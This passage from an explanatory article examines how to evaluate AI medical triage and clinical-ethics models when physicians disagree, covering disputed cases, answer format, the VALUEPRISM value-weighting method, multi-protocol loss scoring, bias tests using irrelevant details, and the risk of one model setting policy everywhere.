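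Kohane had a set of 20 pairs in which one patient came from a clearly sicker group than the other, and his original target rule put the sicker group first. He then made one small change to the rule, giving priority to anyone with eye pain.

| | ACI, original rule | ACI, eye pain first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | −0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini Advanced | −0.05 | 0.17 |

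The change reversed the models' ranking by ACI, which measures improvement. Their ranking by agreement with the target stayed the same under both rules, with Claude first, GPT-4o second and Gemini third. With 20 pairs and three runs, chance could account for much of this difference in stability.

Before Claude saw any examples, its kappa was 1.00 under the original rule and 0.31 under the new one. Claude had not been told how the new rule treated eye pain, so a tester scoring by that rule would have marked it down for failing to guess an unusual preference.

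### What happens to disputed cases

Test designers often set disputed cases aside. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians classified each case independently, then agreed on one label or, for half of the 60 cases, two neighbouring labels. Yamin and colleagues point out that the main analysis of emergencies excluded 384 of the 960 case variants, which came from 12 scenarios including appendicitis, a blood clot in the leg and internal bleeding. The physicians had agreed that these patients needed urgent attention, but were unsure whether they should go to the emergency department at once or see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

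There are three obvious ways to treat these cases, and they give very different impressions:

- Leave them out. ChatGPT Health then recommended the emergency department in 48% of the remaining emergencies.
- Accept either answer. By this standard, the service was right in 99.5% of the 384 responses, according to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues.
- Count them as emergencies. Yamin and colleagues did this in a larger set that also included textbook cases, and report that GPT-5-mini found 42% of emergencies.

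Leaving disputed cases out of a test makes it harder to see how an AI weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. Systems that weigh these errors differently make the same decisions for most patients and differ only on borderline cases, many of which physicians are likely to find hard to classify.

If testers accept either answer in a disputed case, an AI with a consistent policy gets the same score as one that picks between the two answers at random. If they count every disputed case as an emergency, they penalize advice that the physicians considered acceptable. It is therefore better to keep disputed cases in the test and report them separately, with the share of experts who chose each answer.

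### How the answer format affects the score

A model's score can also depend on whether it has to choose a letter or can answer in free text. Free text helped three models with the asthma emergency mentioned earlier. But when Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then ran the original study's 60 cases through six models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, free text made the results worse.

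The table covers the four cases that the original study had classed unambiguously as emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Scored as under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% |

Much of the difference seems to come from converting free-text answers into letters on a scale. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored these answers, and they put every answer they counted as a miss under "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". But the advice was usually more urgent than that. For a patient with a possible diabetic emergency, the models typically gave advice that had no letter on the scale: be seen that day, check blood sugar and ketones now, and go to the emergency department if the readings were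 high or the patient couldn't take them.

About 60% of all free-text answers depended in this way on something the model didn't know. A real patient could reply with the reading, but the test scored the first message as final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore suggest letting models ask questions and scripting the patient's replies, so every model gets the same information.

They also acknowledge that the models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the gap may reflect a real change in the advice. In a related study of small open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could read a case's urgency from a model's internal activity equally well in both formats, which suggests that the difference arises when the model selects its answer. Multiple choice lowered the accuracy of the smallest model and raised that of a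 larger one, so testers can't apply one fixed correction for format.

Some of the apparent errors also come from the answer key. A physician who didn't know how the scoring models had rated the answers reviewed a sample chosen to include difficult ones. On the 15 most contested, the physician's preferred advice fell within the key's accepted range only 6 times. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. Since asthma accounted for most of ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies, the headline result depends heavily on a label that clinicians might dispute. But one physician's opinion doesn't show that the label is wrong, and early signs of failing breathing are a serious reason to send someone to hospital.

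### VALUEPRISM

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 clinical dilemmas with no agreed answer. Each dilemma has two recommendations that a reasonable doctor might make. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The cases range from intensive care and transplants to genetics, so the test is broader than triage. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and edited about half of the rest.

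Each recommendation has tags for four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Each tag shows whether the recommendation promotes the value, violates it or is neutral. Neither the physicians nor the models saw the tags when they chose.

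Twenty-five US physicians answered each of 50 cases once, and 12 language models answered each case ten times. The physicians disagreed widely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

The models, by contrast, rarely changed their answers. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The models were just as consistent on cases that split the physicians as on cases where most physicians agreed. Their written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but the recommendation stayed the same.

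A hospital would have to ask several physicians to find the disputed cases, because it can't find them by asking a model the same question several times and looking for variation. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, since patients shouldn't get different advice because they asked twice.

### Inferring value weights from choices

Chandak and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much weight each physician or model gave to the four values. They coded "promotes" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1, then subtracted the second option's code from the first's to get a difference d for each value. The model is:

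log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

The regression finds the weights (w) that best fit a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases.

Suppose that holding the psychiatric patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice, and that letting the patient go does the reverse. The differences are then 2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice. If a doctor's weights are 0.3 for beneficence, 0.2 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for autonomy and 0.1 for justice, the log-odds of choosing to hold the patient are 2 × (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.1) = −0.4, which is a 40% chance.

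A further formula turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%. This doctor's profile would be 59% autonomy, 19% beneficence, 13% nonmaleficence and 9% justice. The shares depend partly on how consistently a doctor applies their priorities, so a lopsided profile can reflect either strong priorities or consistent choices. If another doctor had the same priorities but applied them more consistently, so that every weight doubled, the share for autonomy would rise to 85%.

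### Comparing models with the physicians' range

Chandak and colleagues then measured how far each model's profile was from the physicians' pooled profile, and how far each physician's profile was from the pooled profile of their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models were no further away than 95% of the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, each gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians.

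This is a better test than agreement with one clinician, because it doesn't penalise a model for taking a position that many physicians share. But it is lenient. The physicians answered each case only once, so some of the spread between them is probably inconsistency rather than a difference in values. For 14 of the 25, the data could not rule out that they weighed all four values equally. Random variation widens the range, which makes it easier for a model to fall inside.

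The test also measures how far a model's priorities are from the panel average, but not in which direction. If the physicians furthest from the average all gave extra weight to autonomy, a model that gave extra weight to justice could be equally far away and pass, even though no physician on the panel had similar priorities. Testers should therefore also report the model's distance from the nearest individual physician.

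The tags are another source of uncertainty. When eight other physicians retagged the cases, their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.527). With the new tags, the models kept roughly the same order by distance from the panel, but only 6 of the 12 kept the same top-ranked value. The finding that GPT-5.2 was further from the panel than Gemini 3 Pro is therefore more reliable than any claim about a particular model's top-ranked value.

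The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through US academic hospitals, and physicians elsewhere may give less weight to autonomy. The cases also forced a choice between two options, whereas a doctor might gather more information, consult a colleague or negotiate with the patient. Without the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the two options about 99% of the time, so the instruction doesn't explain their consistency. Newer models may have different profiles.

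### What testers can score without one right answer

Testers can use five kinds of measure when experts disagree:

- how often the AI agrees with experts, compared with how often they agree with each other
- whether the AI's priorities fall within the experts' range
- how much harm its errors do under each of several stated objectives
- whether it ever makes a choice that is worse on every objective
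- whether irrelevant details change its answers.

A figure like Kohane's 0.23 is easier to interpret when the AI's agreement with experts is compared with the experts' agreement with one another. If clinicians also reached only 0.23 with one another on the same pairs, the model would be about as close to them as a colleague. But an AI can score higher than any expert without having better judgement, because it can always give the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong. If ten experts split six to four on a case, two experts picked at random agree 47% of the time, while an AI that gives the majority's answer agrees with 60% of the experts.

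Measuring harm under several objectives makes explicit the standard by which an AI is judged. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can meet a range of stated priorities instead of scoring only its default behaviour. A single accuracy figure can't show whether it can. In a systematic review, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) found that AI triage models ranked adult emergency patients well, with a pooled AUC of 0.874, but this did not establish that the models made better decisions at the thresholds clinicians use. In the review's projections, AI triage misses 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raises 45 to 120 more false alarms. If a missed illness is as bad as a false alarm, the AI does more harm than good on any combination of these estimates. If it is more than ten times as bad, the AI does more good than harm on all of them. Between those ratios, the result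 depends on which estimates are right.

### Scoring an AI under two protocols

Here is an invented example with 100 casualties and three AI systems. START and CareFlight agree on 90 of the casualties. The remaining ten are breathing fast, but their other signs are good, so START tags them red and CareFlight tags them yellow.

| Casualties | Number | Tagged red by A | Tagged red by B | Tagged red by C |
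|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red under both protocols | 20 | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Red under START only | 10 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Red under neither | 70 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose that missing a red casualty is five times as bad as giving an unnecessary red tag. Under START, system A misses two red casualties and gives four unnecessary red tags, so its loss is 5 × 2 + 4 = 14.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| START: missed, unnecessary | 2, 4 | 10, 4 | 8, 9 |
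| START: loss | 14 | 54 | 49 |
| CareFlight: missed, unnecessary | 1, 13 | 1, 5 | 3, 14 |
| CareFlight: loss | 18 | 10 | 29 |
| Correct if the ten disputed casualties are left out | 94% | 94% | 87% |

System A is best for a service that uses START, and System B is best for one that uses CareFlight. A tester who left out the ten disputed casualties would think A and B were equally good. A tester who used only START's answers would rank B last, below C.

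C is worse than A on both kinds of error under both protocols, so testers can reject it without choosing a protocol or a cost ratio. It also tags five of the ten disputed casualties red, although all ten are alike on every sign the protocols use. It may be responding to something else, such as how hard each person is struggling to breathe, and its developer should find out what.

The same reasoning applies to single decisions. An AI that leaves an ambulance empty while red casualties wait does worse on lives saved, life-years saved and care for the worst off. VALUEPRISM can't detect this sort of mistake, because its designers excluded every case in which one option was better in every respect. Testers need to add such cases and choose the list of objectives carefully, because it may make sense to hold one ambulance back if readiness for a second explosion counts.

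### Irrelevant details

Testers can change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the AI changes its answer. They don't need to know which answer is right, but deciding which details are irrelevant is hard.

In a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers used records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts to pair emergency patients who had seemed about equally urgent on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later got worse. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that three open models picked out the higher-risk patients well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies or frequent visits to the department.

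*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test of 221,556 comparisons using 18 kinds of added detail. Labelling the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. These are the largest effects, so the typical effect was smaller. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

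Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some of the paired phrases differed in medical facts as well as tone. One pair compared a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with a patient who had injected heroin that day, and recent injection carries its own risks. Researchers could test the effect of stigma more cleanly by stating the same fact in two ways, such as "17 visits this year" and "a frequent flyer with 17 visits this year".

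Testers can add a label such as "frequent visitor" to a patient's record to see whether a model reacts to it. To judge whether the reaction is justified, they also need outcomes for patients whose records really contain the label. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same signs, the label may reasonably have some effect on priority.

A patient's sex is harder to classify. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of young women, and the other two models showed gaps in the same direction. The gap disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with a type of raised pressure in the skull that is most common among women of childbearing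 age, while they kept a tumour or other mass among the possible diagnoses for men.

Sex is thus relevant to the diagnosis, and requiring identical diagnoses would mean asking the models to ignore good evidence. But the models rated the women's symptoms about as severe as the men's. Wong concludes that a system should judge urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. This seems right when a less likely diagnosis would be much more dangerous, though the study covers only one set of symptoms.

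The protocol also determines which details are relevant. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests ten models on children's emergency cases, varying details such as crowding in the department while keeping the child's condition the same. The triage scale in that test rates the child's condition and the care the child will need, so crowding should not affect the result. Under SALT, however, a shortage of staff and beds is a proper reason to change a tag. Testers therefore have to write down which details may count before they run the test.

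Disputed cases are especially useful in these tests because the AI's answer is easier to change. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark intended to bias ChatGPT Health's judgement, the share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases with two acceptable answers. Almost all the answers still counted as correct, so the accuracy score did not reflect the effect.

Testers also have to allow for decisions that change at random. When Chandak and colleagues gave models the same cases again, about 3% of decisions changed. Paraphrasing raised this to at most 9%, and reversing the morally important facts raised it to 23%. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias, allows for random variation by looking for changes in more than 5% of pairs. That is sensible for counting changes of any kind, but a smaller effect can matter if it always goes in the same direction, because it will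 not cancel out across many patients as random changes mostly would. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study of over 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux in which the same patients received less urgent scores about 2.1% more often when a model took them to be women.

### When one model makes the choice everywhere

Small effects and defensible preferences both matter more when one model makes many decisions. The United States has over 150 million emergency visits a year. If women made half of those visits and the gap found in Bordeaux applied to all of them, about 1.6 million visits a year would be scored as less urgent because of the patient's sex.

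Scale also changes the risk of a choice that falls within the experts' range. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same condition, and physicians are evenly split over whether it deserves priority. If many physicians decide independently, about 500 of the patients get priority. If every hospital uses the same model, either all 1,000 patients get priority or none do. If the patients later turn out to have needed it, the physicians' decisions will have wrongly denied priority to about 500 of them, and the model's to either none or all 1,000. The expected number of wrong denials is the same if the model was equally likely to choose either way, but the worst case is about twice as many.

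If a single model sets priorities, patients with the same condition get the same treatment wherever they live, and a health service can correct a bad policy for everyone at once. But the health service might take longer to notice that the policy is bad. When physicians differ, researchers can compare patients who got priority with similar patients who didn't, which they can't do if the model treats all similar patients alike.

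Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture". They found no clear difference in how much values varied among their 12 models and among the 25 physicians. But a patient usually deals with whichever model the hospital has bought. Someone who disagrees with a physician can seek a second opinion, but that is of little use with a model if the next hospital runs the same one. Hospitals could consult several models with different priorities, but somebody would still have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers.

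Testers should examine the policy that a model's choices would create across many patients, as well as the individual choices. Suppose one physician in a panel of 25 would never give the last intensive care bed to anyone over 85. A model with the same preference might pass a test that accepts any choice at least one panelist would make. But if testers ran the model on a year of a region's admissions, they would see that no one over 85 ever got the last bed, whereas some do under the current mix of physicians.
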